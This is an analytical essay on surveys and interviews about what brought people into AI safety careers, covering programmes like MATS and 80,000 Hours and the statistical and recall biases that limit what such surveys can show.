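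Three of the eleven named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named 80,000 Hours' writing. Alex Turner read the book in 2017, during a doctorate in AI, and then changed his research topic and supervisor. Stephen Casper moved from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading it. Scott Emmons already wanted a research career and had become interested in ethics through Singer's work, so the book and 80,000 Hours mainly helped him choose a subject.

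Even in a random sample, three out of eleven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 57%. In the 2023 survey, only 4% of respondents named any of Bostrom's writing.

Informal polls can also be misreported. Someone asked people with a machine learning background on the AI Safety Fundamentals course's chat forum what had convinced them, and reported that all three respondents who met the criteria had named *Superintelligence*. Another forum member then said they remembered being asked and had not mentioned the book. Either this person was not one of the three, or the summary was wrong.

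Training programmes come up more often in the interviews than any book. Six of the eleven had done a fellowship or internship at MIRI, FHI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. A seventh, Ramana Kumar, met collaborators at a MIRI workshop, won a grant with one of them, and had come to DeepMind's attention by the time it was setting up a safety team. But people tend to apply for such programmes after they become interested. Turner, for example, worked through a lot of mathematics from MIRI's reading guide before he applied to CHAI. The internship helped him do safety research but wasn't the reason he wanted to do it.

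### What people said they needed

AI Safety Support's early 2021 survey covered people at an earlier stage, many of whom were interested in the field but did not work in it. It asked what information they lacked, what would help them, and why they did not work on AI safety. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares the answers of people in industry and academics. People in industry more often wanted jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to prove themselves to employers. Academics more often wanted reading lists, overviews and project ideas, and worried less about funding, perhaps because a university was already paying them.

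One of the organisers commented that they had spread the survey as widely as they could. Judging by when the answers arrived, the organiser estimated that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The results may therefore mostly reflect what Miles's viewers wanted. The survey did not ask what had brought respondents to AI safety, but if the estimate is right, Miles's videos had reached about half of them. He still does not appear among the 25 influences in Open Philanthropy's 2023 table. His viewers may have been too new to the field for a funder to know them, or they may have watched the videos and credited something else.

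The organiser also remembered that a substantial share of respondents had asked for help that already existed, but could only guess that it was between 20% and 70%. Even the lower figure suggests that some interested people were held up because they didn't know about existing programmes, which a new programme would not fix.

The same analysis includes a survey of 61 people who took the AI Safety Fundamentals course. Most of them planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and only two said they would seek funding.

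### A survey of what persuaded people

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, surveyed effective altruists and rationalists to find out which arguments about AI risk had persuaded people. The form took five to ten minutes and went to people whether or not they thought AI safety important. This is a sensible design, because it allows a comparison between people the arguments had persuaded and people who had heard them but remained unconvinced. The survey also asked when respondents had first heard of AI safety.

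Apart Research made some of its survey questions ambiguous on purpose, and at least one reader gave up because the form required answers to questions they could not answer accurately. Apart Research reworded several questions while the survey was running and told people who had already answered that they need not do so again, so the data mix answers to two versions of the form.

Apart Research expected about 100 responses to its survey and got 70. It had promised to publish the results on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but a later comment offered anonymised results privately to anyone interested. The comment described the survey as "basically, 'what converted you'" and included no findings.

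### Surveys since 2025

The newer surveys mostly cover topics other than what brought people into the field. For example, Conor's *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* reports that employers found it hard to hire chiefs of staff and people with policy experience.

MATS came closer in the third quarter of 2025, when it asked its former fellows how the programme had helped them. It got 123 responses, from its earliest cohorts to the most recent:

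| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills were the single item alumni named most often, with 32 mentions. MATS concludes that connections and validation came up more often than skills, but this is true only if the CV, connections and reference are added together, for 75 mentions. What seems to matter most can depend on how finely a survey divides its categories.

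MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. The survey also provides little evidence about why fellows wanted to work on AI safety, because most presumably already wanted to before they applied. About 2,200 people competed for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort.

Some newcomers to AI safety are much older than a typical fellow. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field, and with seven people who hire or place staff. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as law, government and healthcare. They said they were motivated by concern about catastrophe, a wish to use their experience on something important, and a sense of responsibility that was sometimes strengthened by parenthood. Five interviewees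 attributed the influx to public discussion of AI risk reaching people far outside the existing community, and to job losses in government, charities and large technology companies that had left experienced people looking for work with a purpose.

These interviewees were also a skewed sample, since most got in touch because of an earlier article in the same series. Their accounts are interesting partly because many had not succeeded. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs, and most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences.

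Five people on the hiring side said that the questions meant to test a candidate's values really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events the candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. This complicates every survey of AI safety workers, because if employers prefer people who have been to conferences, many of the employees surveyed will have been to them. Some will truthfully say that going helped them get the job, although the employer might otherwise have hired somebody equally good who had never been.

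### Nanda and Hobbhahn

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal could not publish what respondents had written in the funder's surveys, so she asked nine people she thought were doing high-impact work how they had come to it. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, answered in his own words:

1. At 14 he read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, and through it found LessWrong and effective altruism.
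2. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer camp, where he took in ideas about ambition and clear thinking and met people from the community.
3. At Cambridge he made friends through the effective altruism group and began to wonder whether to act on its ideas in his career. He still expected to go into finance, and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague".
4. In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours. It convinced him to stop waiting until he was certain and start gathering information. The adviser also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but had not had the nerve to approach.
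5. He finished his degree in 2020. The pandemic had made a master's course unappealing, and he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Instead he spent a year on three AI safety internships, at FHI, DeepMind and CHAI.
6. Anthropic offered him a job, and he got on very well with his mentor there, Chris Olah. After that he was sure to stay in the field.

The first four steps, Yudkowsky's writing, ESPR, university groups and 80,000 Hours, each have their own row in Open Philanthropy's 2023 table. If Nanda had named those four, he would have had no answers left for the internships, Olah or the pandemic. The table also wouldn't show the order of the steps, which seems to matter here. The call with 80,000 Hours worked on Nanda, who already knew the arguments and had friends who took them seriously, but it might have done very little for a student who had never heard of AI safety.

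Nanda's year of internships showed him that AI safety was a job he could get and learn to do, even though he thinks his work at FHI achieved almost nothing for the world and his time at CHAI was "a bit of a mess" because he was working remotely, eight time zones away. Bergal suspects that many programmes and events help in the same way, by making a career change feel like a real option to someone who had only read about the subject online.

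After someone gave Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence* in 2015, he studied cognitive science and computer science at the same time, then took a master's and started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, paid him to do safety research on the side. He paused the doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. There he decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers', and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them.

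Hobbhahn says the personal grants left him with "no excuse anymore". He had wanted to work on AI safety but worried about money and a stable career until he got a grant. He was also encouraged that somebody thought he was worth betting on. The grants don't seem to have changed his views about AI, so a survey about what convinces people might miss their effect entirely. Only two of the 61 people on the AI Safety Fundamentals course planned to ask for funding, so grants may matter a great deal to a few people at the right moment and hardly at all to most.

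MATS gave Hobbhahn time to work out a research agenda and introduced him to Apollo's first staff. His mentor there, Evan Hubinger, was among those who encouraged him to start Apollo. Hobbhahn is certain that Apollo would not exist without MATS. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which reports an earlier survey of former fellows, quotes an answer about what would have happened to Apollo without MATS. That answer may well have been Hobbhahn's own, so it may not be independent confirmation.

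### Chance, failure and people who recruit people

Several of the other stories depend on chance. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, went to California for what he thought would be three days and stayed six weeks. At a workshop there, a researcher offered him a job teaching on Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. That job led to an internship, which led him to his current employer. Adam Kaufman thinks he probably owes his job at Redwood to a conversation with its chief executive in a hot tub at a student retreat. Funders can't plan conversations like these, so the best they can do is pay for events that often bring newcomers and professionals together.

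Failed applications can matter too. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, ranked seven influences by importance, with his university's effective altruism group first and his own research fellowship at MATS last. His unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, came sixth. Applying had led him to read work that still shapes how he runs MATS. A survey that lists helpful organisations is unlikely to prompt respondents to tick one that rejected them.

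Nadeau and Kidd each learned from one of the eleven researchers interviewed earlier. Nadeau learned practical machine learning from Stephen Casper, who had left biology after reading *Superintelligence*. Kidd's mentor at MATS was John Wentworth, who had started safety research after a MIRI fellowship and a grant. These links make it very hard to divide the credit. If Nadeau credits Casper, for example, that answer leaves out the book that changed Casper's plans.

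### How Bergal chose and presented the stories

Bergal says she cherry-picked the stories to some extent. She wanted people who had started within the past five years and whose work was already visibly useful, so the stories leave out people who went to the same workshops but returned to their old careers. She also chose from people close to her work. Nadeau and Catherine Brewer are her colleagues, and Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Aric Floyd have run or worked for projects her team funds. Three of the nine were at Harvard, and all three credit the AI safety community there.

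All the life stories except Nanda's are summaries by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Bergal printed each story beside the person's own remarks about what had mattered most. The summaries are neater than the remarks. According to Claude's summary, Weinberg ran a conference called Manifest and then started another, The Curve. Weinberg herself says she took the risk partly because a friend called Austin raised her confidence just enough, and partly because she had seen a small, messy team put together an earlier conference, Future Forum, almost from nothing.

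## How the form of the question changes the answer

Rachel Weinberg's own remarks and the summary of her life describe the same events but assign credit differently. Open Philanthropy had the same problem in its 2020 survey because it asked 217 people what had helped them, first from memory and then with a list of 34 influences in front of them.

Several influences ranked high both before and after people saw the list, but the rankings of others changed a lot. Local and university groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people answered from memory, but fourth on one measure and seventh on another after people saw the list. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th place to first or second.

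Open Philanthropy's jump is fairly easy to explain, since people may have been crediting it for its grants or trying to please it. Rose has no clear explanation for why groups fell in the ranking. Perhaps people tend to remember a student club when they tell the story of how they got started, while a list reminds them of institutes and employers that came later.

The 2023 survey fits this pattern. The table in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* covers only answers that respondents gave from memory, and university groups come first in it, far ahead of Open Philanthropy. They rank first because the table uses the kind of question they had done best on three years earlier. They might have dropped again if respondents had chosen from a list.

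### When the same person gives two answers

Rose also checked in detail whether 50 respondents' choices from the list agreed with the four top factors they had already named from memory.

Suppose Dev's four factors are his mother, a physics teacher, a friend and LessWrong. When he chooses three influences from the list, LessWrong should be one of them, since he has already put it above everything else there. The other two can be anything on the list, because he may have left them out earlier only because he was limited to four. But if he chooses 80,000 Hours, CEA and FHI, he contradicts his first answer by ranking all three above LessWrong.

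About 20% of the 50, or about ten people, did something like this. If Rose picked the 50 at random, the figure for all respondents could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Even that understates how unstable the answers were, because someone whose four factors were all relatives and character traits had no earlier choice to contradict.

The list may have reminded Dev of a careers call he had forgotten, in which case his second answer is the better one. Rose accepts that a list can help people remember, but only the things on it, and this one didn't include physics teachers.

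Rose also suspects that people asked "did this organization help you?" sometimes answer whether they like the organization instead, without noticing. The form may have encouraged this, because Open Philanthropy asked people how each influence had affected them and then how they felt about that influence.

The wording may have mattered too. The question people answered from memory was about their expected impact on the world compared with that of their peers, while the later one was about which influences had "the biggest positive impact on you". A workshop that made someone much happier but no more useful would fit only the later question.

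Rethink Priorities warns of a similar mismatch in its 2020 EA Survey. The survey asked what had helped people's ability to do good and, separately, what had harmed their involvement in the movement, so comparing the answers doesn't show whether something did more good than harm.

You would also expect some inconsistency from tired people. Rose describes the respondents as "humans filling out very long web forms", which required a lot of hard thinking about what might have happened otherwise.

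The explanation matters because reminders would make the answers from the list more accurate and liking would make them less accurate. By default, Rose is more suspicious of the answers from the list, for the same reason people distrust answers to leading questions, but doesn't claim to know which answers are more accurate overall. Open Philanthropy could use data it already has to check whether people who changed their answers mostly moved towards influences they had rated more warmly. If so, liking is probably part of the reason.

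Answers from memory are also subject to prompting. Open Philanthropy told respondents to "cast as wide a net as possible" and not to limit themselves to effective altruism, but they all knew what the survey was about. Rose calls this "background prompting" and doesn't know how large its effect was.

### Do four flawed measures average out?

The four measures from the 2020 survey differ in two ways: whether respondents had seen the list, and whether small effects count.

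| | Only the largest effects count | Effects of any size count |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | Share of top factors | Share of respondents mentioning an influence |
| Answers with the list | Share of top influences | Impact points |

Rose recommends weighing the measures about equally because none is clearly better than the rest. The list may bias the measures in the bottom row, and those in the top row are either noisy or ignore the size of an effect.

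One could also argue for ignoring small effects altogether, because people may overrate the less obvious events in their lives, such as a literature class that they guess made them more empathetic. If so, only the middle column of the table is worth using. Rose finds this view plausible but isn't sure how far to accept it.

Averaging helps with some errors and not with others. You can think of each score like this:

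score = true effect + error shared by all four measures + error specific to this measure

Suppose an influence deserves 5% of the credit, but people overstate it by 2 percentage points on each of four measures because they want to please the funder. The measures also have their own errors of +3, −1, −3 and +1 points, so the scores are 10%, 6%, 4% and 8%. Averaging them gives 7%, which cancels the separate errors but keeps the 2-point bias. Adding ten more measures with the same bias would not remove it.

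If the specific errors were independent and about the same size, averaging four measures would halve the typical error. In practice they won't cancel that well, because measures in the same row share some of their errors. People chose their top factors from their own brainstorming notes, so a club they forgot to note is undercounted on both measures in the top row. Both measures in the bottom row share the effects of the list. If the errors within each row were identical, averaging all four measures would be no better than averaging two, and would reduce the typical error by about 30%.

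All four measures rely on the same people, the same memories and the same reader, and the weighted versions share the same guesses about the value of people's careers. If an influence does well on all four, you can be fairly confident that its success doesn't depend on whether people saw a list. Seven influences did well on most of the measures, which is good evidence that their success isn't due to a quirk of wording, but it doesn't rule out errors that every measure shares.

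Rose tells readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's high ranks on the measures that used the list. Averaging its four ranks would instead place it about eighth. Discounting a measure is better than averaging when there is a specific reason to distrust it, because averaging would only reduce the bias without removing it.

Equal weighting is a reasonable default for the other influences, but a funder with a particular decision could do better by choosing the measures that fit it. For example, a funder considering a retreat for 20 people wants to know about large effects on a few people, while one considering a newsletter wants to know about small effects on many.

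### Sorting what people wrote

A drawback of open-ended questions is that somebody has to sort the answers. According to Open Philanthropy, Rose read and labelled every response by hand, and a colleague, Bastian Stern, checked the data and analysis.

The hardest decisions were about friends. Rose counted a friend as the introduction only if the friend was central to what happened, so "My friend recommended I check out the Sequences" counted as the Sequences. A friend who had explained Singer's thought experiment about a drowning child didn't count either.

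The rule moved about 22 people out of the personal contact category, which cut its share from 36% to about a quarter. Personal contact ranked first either way, but the count without the rule would make friends look much more important.

Rose admits in a footnote that the distinction "may be ill-advised and inconsistent". It treats the friend as replaceable, but Open Philanthropy did not consider replaceability anywhere else in this analysis, so the rule favours books over friends. Someone who credited MacAskill's book might have been just as impressed by Ord's, but Rose still gave MacAskill the credit.

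A fixed list of answers causes a different problem. In the EA Survey, people choose a source and can then add details in their own words. A commenter from that survey noted that Singer is among the names written most often in these details, if all references to him are combined, but 80,000 Hours is not. This is probably because 80,000 Hours has its own box, and people who had ticked it saw no need to write the name again. A count of written mentions would make 80,000 Hours look much less important than a count of ticks does.

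Results also depend on how broad the categories are. In 2020, Rose counted "Finding 80K online" and "80k Coaching" as the same organisation, which is sensible but raises the total for 80,000 Hours relative to anything that runs only one programme. In the 2023 table, seven authors and blogs have separate rows and 106 mentions in total, compared with 82 for university groups. Some people probably named two authors, so the mentions come from fewer than 106 people, but a single row for writing might well have come first.

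### Do people know why they chose their careers?

All of these surveys assume that people know what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) challenged this assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, whose opening examples include the question "Why did you take that job?" They argued that people can't observe the mental processes behind their choices. Instead, people work out what would plausibly have caused such a choice and report that.

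In one well-known experiment, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose by position but said they chose for quality.

On this view, people can correctly report why they entered the field when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, such as a fellowship that led straight to a job offer. They might overlook the influence of a chance seat beside the right person at dinner, and they might give a famous book too much credit because it is the kind of thing that changes people's minds.

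Later critics thought this too pessimistic. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the evidence selective and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that some people in the stocking experiment may have heard "why?" as a request to justify their choice, not to identify its cause. This could easily happen in a career survey. Someone who has just told a funder that they work on AI safety may want to give a good reason for it, such as an argument they read, when they actually entered the field because their friends were in it.

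The best recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people to make 100 choices between two homes or two films, which differed in nine features such as size or plot. Participants then said how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these answers with a statistical model of their choices.

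The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices, which suggests that participants knew something the observers didn't. Morris and colleagues argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's accuracy by assuming that everyone weighs every feature, which only 40% of their own participants did.

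But these participants were describing choices they had made minutes earlier, while Open Philanthropy's respondents were describing a handful of decisions spread over years, with no set of 100 similar choices to learn from. According to *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, people are especially likely to get their reasons wrong when the influence was subtle, surprising or long ago. They are much better at reporting what they felt or did than at explaining why.

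Survey respondents can probably say accurately whether they went to a club, roughly when, and whom they met there. Their judgement that the club mattered more than a book is less reliable, and most of the rankings depend on judgements of that kind.

### The best age to hear about it

Open Philanthropy also asked respondents what would have been the best age for them to hear about these ideas, "for whatever you take 'best' to mean". It reports that 82% answered, and that the mean and median were both about 16, roughly four years before most of them actually heard about the ideas.

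These figures also depend on how Rose converted answers into numbers. Rose used the middle of any range, so "in high school" became 16. If many people gave answers like that, the result would be near 16 even if some of them meant their final year. Six people said something like "the earlier the better", which Rose counted as 12. Leaving them out raises the mean to 16.3 and the median to 16.5. Three people said it would have been best to hear at age 0.

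Many respondents wished they had known before university because it would have changed what they studied. Some wished they had done their soul-searching by then. A few already cared about ethics in their early teens and were disappointed by how little ordinary charitable activities seemed to achieve.

Rose gives two reasons for distrusting these answers. Respondents may want, perhaps unconsciously, to present themselves as people who would always have been sympathetic. They may also remember their younger selves as more like their present selves than they were.

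An experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, shows how this second error can happen. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, and those who believed they had freely chosen to write it tended to move towards the essay's view. When the researchers asked these participants what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that it had changed.

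Writing an essay in a laboratory is very different from changing careers, but people who now work on AI safety may similarly feel that they always cared about the distant future. They would then overestimate how receptive they were at 14, and give too little credit to whatever persuaded them and too much to traits such as "inherent altruism". Hindsight could therefore lower the scores of books and programmes while a wish to please the funder raises them, and the surveys cannot show which effect is larger.

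Rose still became more optimistic about outreach in high schools. This seems reasonable for the answers about what to study. People know which degree they took and whether it turned out to be useful, but it is much harder for them to know whether they would have listened at 14.

Some respondents had heard about AI safety early, so their answers rely less on imagination. Of those who had heard by 18, about 6% wished it had been later. That is only three people, and people who were put off by hearing about it early were unlikely to be in the survey.

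Rose's conclusion also fits an argument others were already making. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, published the month the survey began, Buck (2020) argued that effective altruists had become too pessimistic about such outreach after several attempts disappointed the people running them. Buck credits a number of the points to Claire Zabel, who led the survey with Rose.

People can wish they had heard about a field earlier and still oppose recruiting teenagers into it. In *Joey's quick takes*, Joey describes discovering effective altruism in their early 20s and thinks hearing about it sooner would have helped. But Joey opposes outreach to people under 20, because it feels like targeting the naive and because people that young have years to lose interest before they can do much.

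## The people these surveys miss

Open Philanthropy's two surveys went to people who were already in the field or seemed likely to enter it. Someone who hears about AI safety at 15, loses interest and becomes a vet will probably never get one of these questionnaires. Researchers call this selection on the outcome, because it leaves out the people who did not enter the field and could have served as a comparison. Rose describes the 2020 data as mainly about "success stories".

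A funder can therefore learn from the answers how many people in the field went to a student group, but not how many student group attendees entered the field.

### Two student groups with the same score

Imagine 1,000 students with similar abilities and interests. Twenty of them go into AI safety, and five of those twenty came through a student group. If you surveyed the twenty, 25% would credit the group, which happens to be the share that credited university groups in 2023. But the group's record depends on how many students joined it:

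| | If 200 students joined | If 50 students joined |
|---|---|---|
| Members who entered the field | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Other students who entered | 15 of 800 (1.9%) | 15 of 950 (1.6%) |
| Share of entrants who credit the group | 25% | 25% |

If, without their group, members would have entered the field at the same rate as everyone else, about four of the large group's 200 members would have entered anyway, so that group added roughly one person. Only one of the small group's 50 members would have entered anyway, so it added about four.

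The missing number is the share of all similar students who joined the group. If 250 of the 1,000 had joined, members and non-members would have entered the field at the same rate, 2%. If 300 had joined, members would have been less likely to enter than other students, and the survey result would still have been 25%.

You could estimate this number without tracking down all 1,000 students by asking 200 of the 980 who did not enter the field whether they had joined the group. About 40 would say yes if the group had 200 members, and about nine if it had 50. Medical researchers use the same method to study rare diseases, comparing the habits of patients with those of similar healthy people.

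### Finding similar people

It is harder to make sure the two sets of people are similar, because students who join an AI safety group are probably more interested in AI safety than those who don't. If the 50 members were the students at the university most interested in AI safety, 10% of them might have entered the field without the group.

Programmes that reject most applicants have an easier way to find a comparison group. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) found that none of 17 talent programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, had published a comparison with rejected applicants or anyone else. It suggests comparing applicants who just made the cut-off with those who just missed it, and checking whether each was working full time on AI safety 18 months later. Much of this information is on public profiles, so applicants would not have to fill in a form. Most cohorts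 are too small to give a clear answer alone, so several programmes would need to pool their data.

The idea works only if the people on either side of the cutoff are about equally strong. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

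Rejected applicants can also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants to one cohort, or 26%, had applied before. Some people who just miss one cohort will get into a later one or another fellowship, so comparing them with those accepted would make the programme look less useful than it was.

A commenter wanted MATS to choose at random among its best applicants for one round. MATS objected that it may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities, and that taking even slightly weaker fellows could be a serious loss. This objection doesn't apply to studying near misses from past rounds, because MATS has already turned them down.

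Comparing a fellowship's accepted and rejected applicants would show whether the fellowship helps people who already want to work on AI safety. It wouldn't show what made them want to, and it can't be done for a book or an open discussion group, because neither has rejected applicants to compare.

### People who were never persuaded, and people who left

People who came across the ideas but did not act on them are probably the largest missing group. The EA Survey is open to them, but few answer it. Rethink Charity estimated that the 2019 survey reached only a tiny fraction of 1% of people who had visited the 80,000 Hours or GiveWell websites.

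The surveys also miss people who got involved and then left. The most useful evidence about them starts from a list made before anyone knew who would stay. In *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, Todd (2020) checked how many of the 69 people at a 2014 CEA weekend retreat were still involved six years later. About ten (14%) had dropped out, and others had become less involved. None of the 14 staff had clearly left, and only one of the 24 speakers had. Excluding speakers, 20% had dropped out.

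Todd counted people as still involved if they were doing something comparable to keeping Giving What We Can's pledge, which is a low bar. Even so, the method is good, because a conference's organisers could apply it to their own attendance list and learn what happened to everyone who came, including people no adviser would recommend for a survey.

Todd also cites an estimate based on the EA Survey. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, by Todd's count, and 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined the movement by 2014. This suggests that about 40% left within four years. But only 813 of the 2014 respondents considered themselves part of the movement, according to the forum's wiki entry. If you start from 813, nobody seems to have left. Rethink Priorities also warns that people can be active in the movement without filling in the survey.

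*Retention in EA* (West, 2021) asked roughly 20 people why others leave EA. The main reasons they gave were being unable to contribute, not fitting in or falling out with someone, major events such as having a child, and burnout. Most respondents organised local groups, so even this study of leavers relied mainly on people who had stayed.

If some people leave because they can't find a way to contribute, the survey results reflect both what persuades people and what gets them hired. A book might convince a hundred readers to work on AI safety, of whom five find jobs. A fellowship might accept ten people who were already convinced, of whom eight find jobs. The fellowship would probably get more mentions in a survey of the field, although the book persuaded far more people.

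### People the advisers did not know

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey left out people who were too new or too established to be invited, and Open Philanthropy expects that it also missed some whom it or its advisers had misjudged. The ratings of the 60 junior researchers suggest that such mistakes are common, since an adviser might well have passed over the one first rated "below average".

An engineer who became worried about AI on the job and moved to a safety team without ever meeting an effective altruist would not have met Open Philanthropy's conditions for inclusion either. The survey can't show how common such people were. If there were many, the survey would overstate effective altruism's share of the credit across the whole field, even if every respondent answered accurately.

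### Why there were so few complaints

Rose reports that in 2020, negative answers made up less than 10% of the impact points for all but a few of the 34 influences. This is good evidence that people who stayed rarely thought an influence had set them back, especially since Open Philanthropy had encouraged respondents to pass on even weak criticisms. It is much weaker evidence that the influences rarely put people off.

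Suppose 100 people go to a workshop, and ten of them enter the field and later take the survey. Nine say the workshop helped them, which scores 3 points each, and one says it slightly hindered them, which scores −1. Negative answers make up about 4% of the workshop's points. The score would be the same whether none of the other 90 disliked the workshop or 30 of them disliked it so much that they never thought about AI safety again.

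Those 30 people matter to the field only if some of them would otherwise have joined it. The loss could be larger than the gain if the workshop attracted people who were already close to changing career, but the field may have lost nobody if they were only mildly curious. The funder would need to ask them how close they were.

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal acknowledges that field-building can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. She thinks the benefits have probably been much larger than the harms, but bases this on her overall assessment of the work. The 2023 survey can't show whether she is right, because anyone completely alienated would not have been invited.

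The surveys do include some people who were partly put off. In the 2020 EA Survey, about a quarter of respondents answered an optional question on what they disliked about effective altruism. The most common complaints included elitism and a lack of diversity. Rethink Priorities also found that highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to say that personal contacts, LessWrong or the movement's forum had harmed their involvement, probably because they had had more contact with all three.

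The influences that annoy people who stay in the field may not be the ones that drive the most people away. If an influence drove away everyone who disliked it, a survey of those who stayed would turn up no complaints about it. A student group would learn more about why people leave by emailing those who came to one meeting and never returned.

### When organisations suggest the respondents

Open Philanthropy learned of some respondents through organisations that they or other respondents later credited. This can raise those organisations' scores even if everyone answers honestly.

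Imagine two fellowships, A and B, each credited by 20% of people in the field. A funder wants to survey 100 people. It finds 70 in a neutral way and asks A's staff to suggest the other 30, and they name their own graduates. Suppose 60% of A's graduates credit A and 10% credit B.

| | Credit A | Credit B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 people found in a neutral way | 14 | 14 |
| 30 graduates of A | 18 | 3 |
| All 100 respondents | 32% | 17% |

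A now looks nearly twice as influential as B, although they are equally influential in the field as a whole. The bias also lowers B's score, because A's graduates took places that would have gone to people more likely to mention B.

If the funder records who suggested each person, it can check how much those suggestions affect the results by leaving out the people a given source suggested. Rethink Priorities ran this check on the 2020 EA Survey, and again in 2024. In 2020, 25% of respondents came through a link from 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to around 8%. This implies that about 27% of the people who used the link first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours, more than three times the rate among everyone else.

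As in 2024, the correction goes too far, but it gives a lower limit, and 80,000 Hours was still one of the two most common answers. Open Philanthropy has not published a similar check for either of its surveys, so readers can't tell whether the bias is closer to one percentage point or ten.

The same bias could affect the 2020 weights, since a stranger would tend to get a lower weight than an equally able person who had worked with an adviser. If the advisers' organisations had helped the people the advisers knew best, those organisations would gain from both the invitations and the weights.

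### How much of the field the 2020 survey reached

Open Philanthropy has a good reply to some of these worries. Rose argues that the people Open Philanthropy was looking for are rare, so its 217 respondents were probably a substantial fraction of them. David Moss of Rethink Priorities, who works on the EA Survey, agreed that Open Philanthropy seemed to have reached a very large proportion of a small population. The high response rate also leaves little room for bias from people who didn't reply.

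Surveying most of a small group also makes the results less subject to chance. Todd mentions an estimate by 80,000 Hours that only about 300 longtermists had the ability and commitment for the career changes it valued most. If Open Philanthropy's target group was that size and the 217 respondents were a random sample of it, the margin of error on a result of 50% would be about 3.5 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 points if they came from a very large population.

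The share of the population that the survey reached depends on whom you include. The 217 respondents could be most of the people whom well-connected advisers considered promising in 2020, but a much smaller share of everyone doing valuable work. Moss's argument is therefore strong for the group Open Philanthropy set out to study, but weaker for AI safety as a whole.

A high response rate also can't correct for surveying only people who entered the field. In the example of the 1,000 students, a survey that reached all 20 who entered AI safety would have a perfect response rate and no sampling error. Yet 25% of them would credit the student group whether it had 50 members or 200.

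## What the answers can and cannot say about a programme's value

Suppose a funder somehow learned that exactly a quarter of people in AI safety owed something to their student group, with no errors of memory or sampling. It still couldn't work out what the groups were worth. Groups with the same share of the credit can differ several-fold in how many people they bring in, and one may cost ten times as much as another. The funder needs a calculation like this:

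value per dollar = (people reached × change in each person's chance of doing the work × worth of the work − harm) ÷ cost

Suppose a fellowship costs $1 million and accepts 50 people, each of whom has a 30% chance of an AI safety career without it and a 40% chance with it. The fellowship adds five careers on average, at $200,000 each. If its interviews also put off one person who would otherwise have entered the field, it adds only four, at $250,000 each. Whether the fellowship is worth its cost also depends on the value of each added career.

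The surveys provide only part of this:

| Term | What the surveys offer | What a funder needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Nothing | Attendance records |
| Change in the chance | The opinions of people who entered the field | A comparison with similar people |
| Worth of the work | Advisers' guesses in 2020 | A view on which careers reduce the risks from AI |
| Harm | Complaints from people who stayed | Accounts from people who left, and a record of what everyone went on to do |
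| Cost | Nothing | Budgets, plus the time of volunteers and participants |

Respondents' answers help most in estimating how much a programme changed their chance of entering the field. Even for this estimate, the published results use little of what respondents know. Open Philanthropy told its 2020 respondents that it would ask whether another event would have had a similar effect, but none of its four measures uses the answers.

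Often the true answer is that a programme got someone into the field sooner. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, its author Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, became useful much faster because of a career grant and a fellowship, but would probably have found a way in eventually without them. A year's head start is about 3% of a 30-year career, but it is 20% of the next five years, if most of the useful work has to happen then.

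Short timelines can also make a new recruit less valuable. A commenter on the same post expects AI to overtake top human experts in 2028, and guesses that half of the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI's research ability. Another commenter replied that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, not through research. Surveys of past recruits cannot settle this disagreement about what new recruits will contribute.

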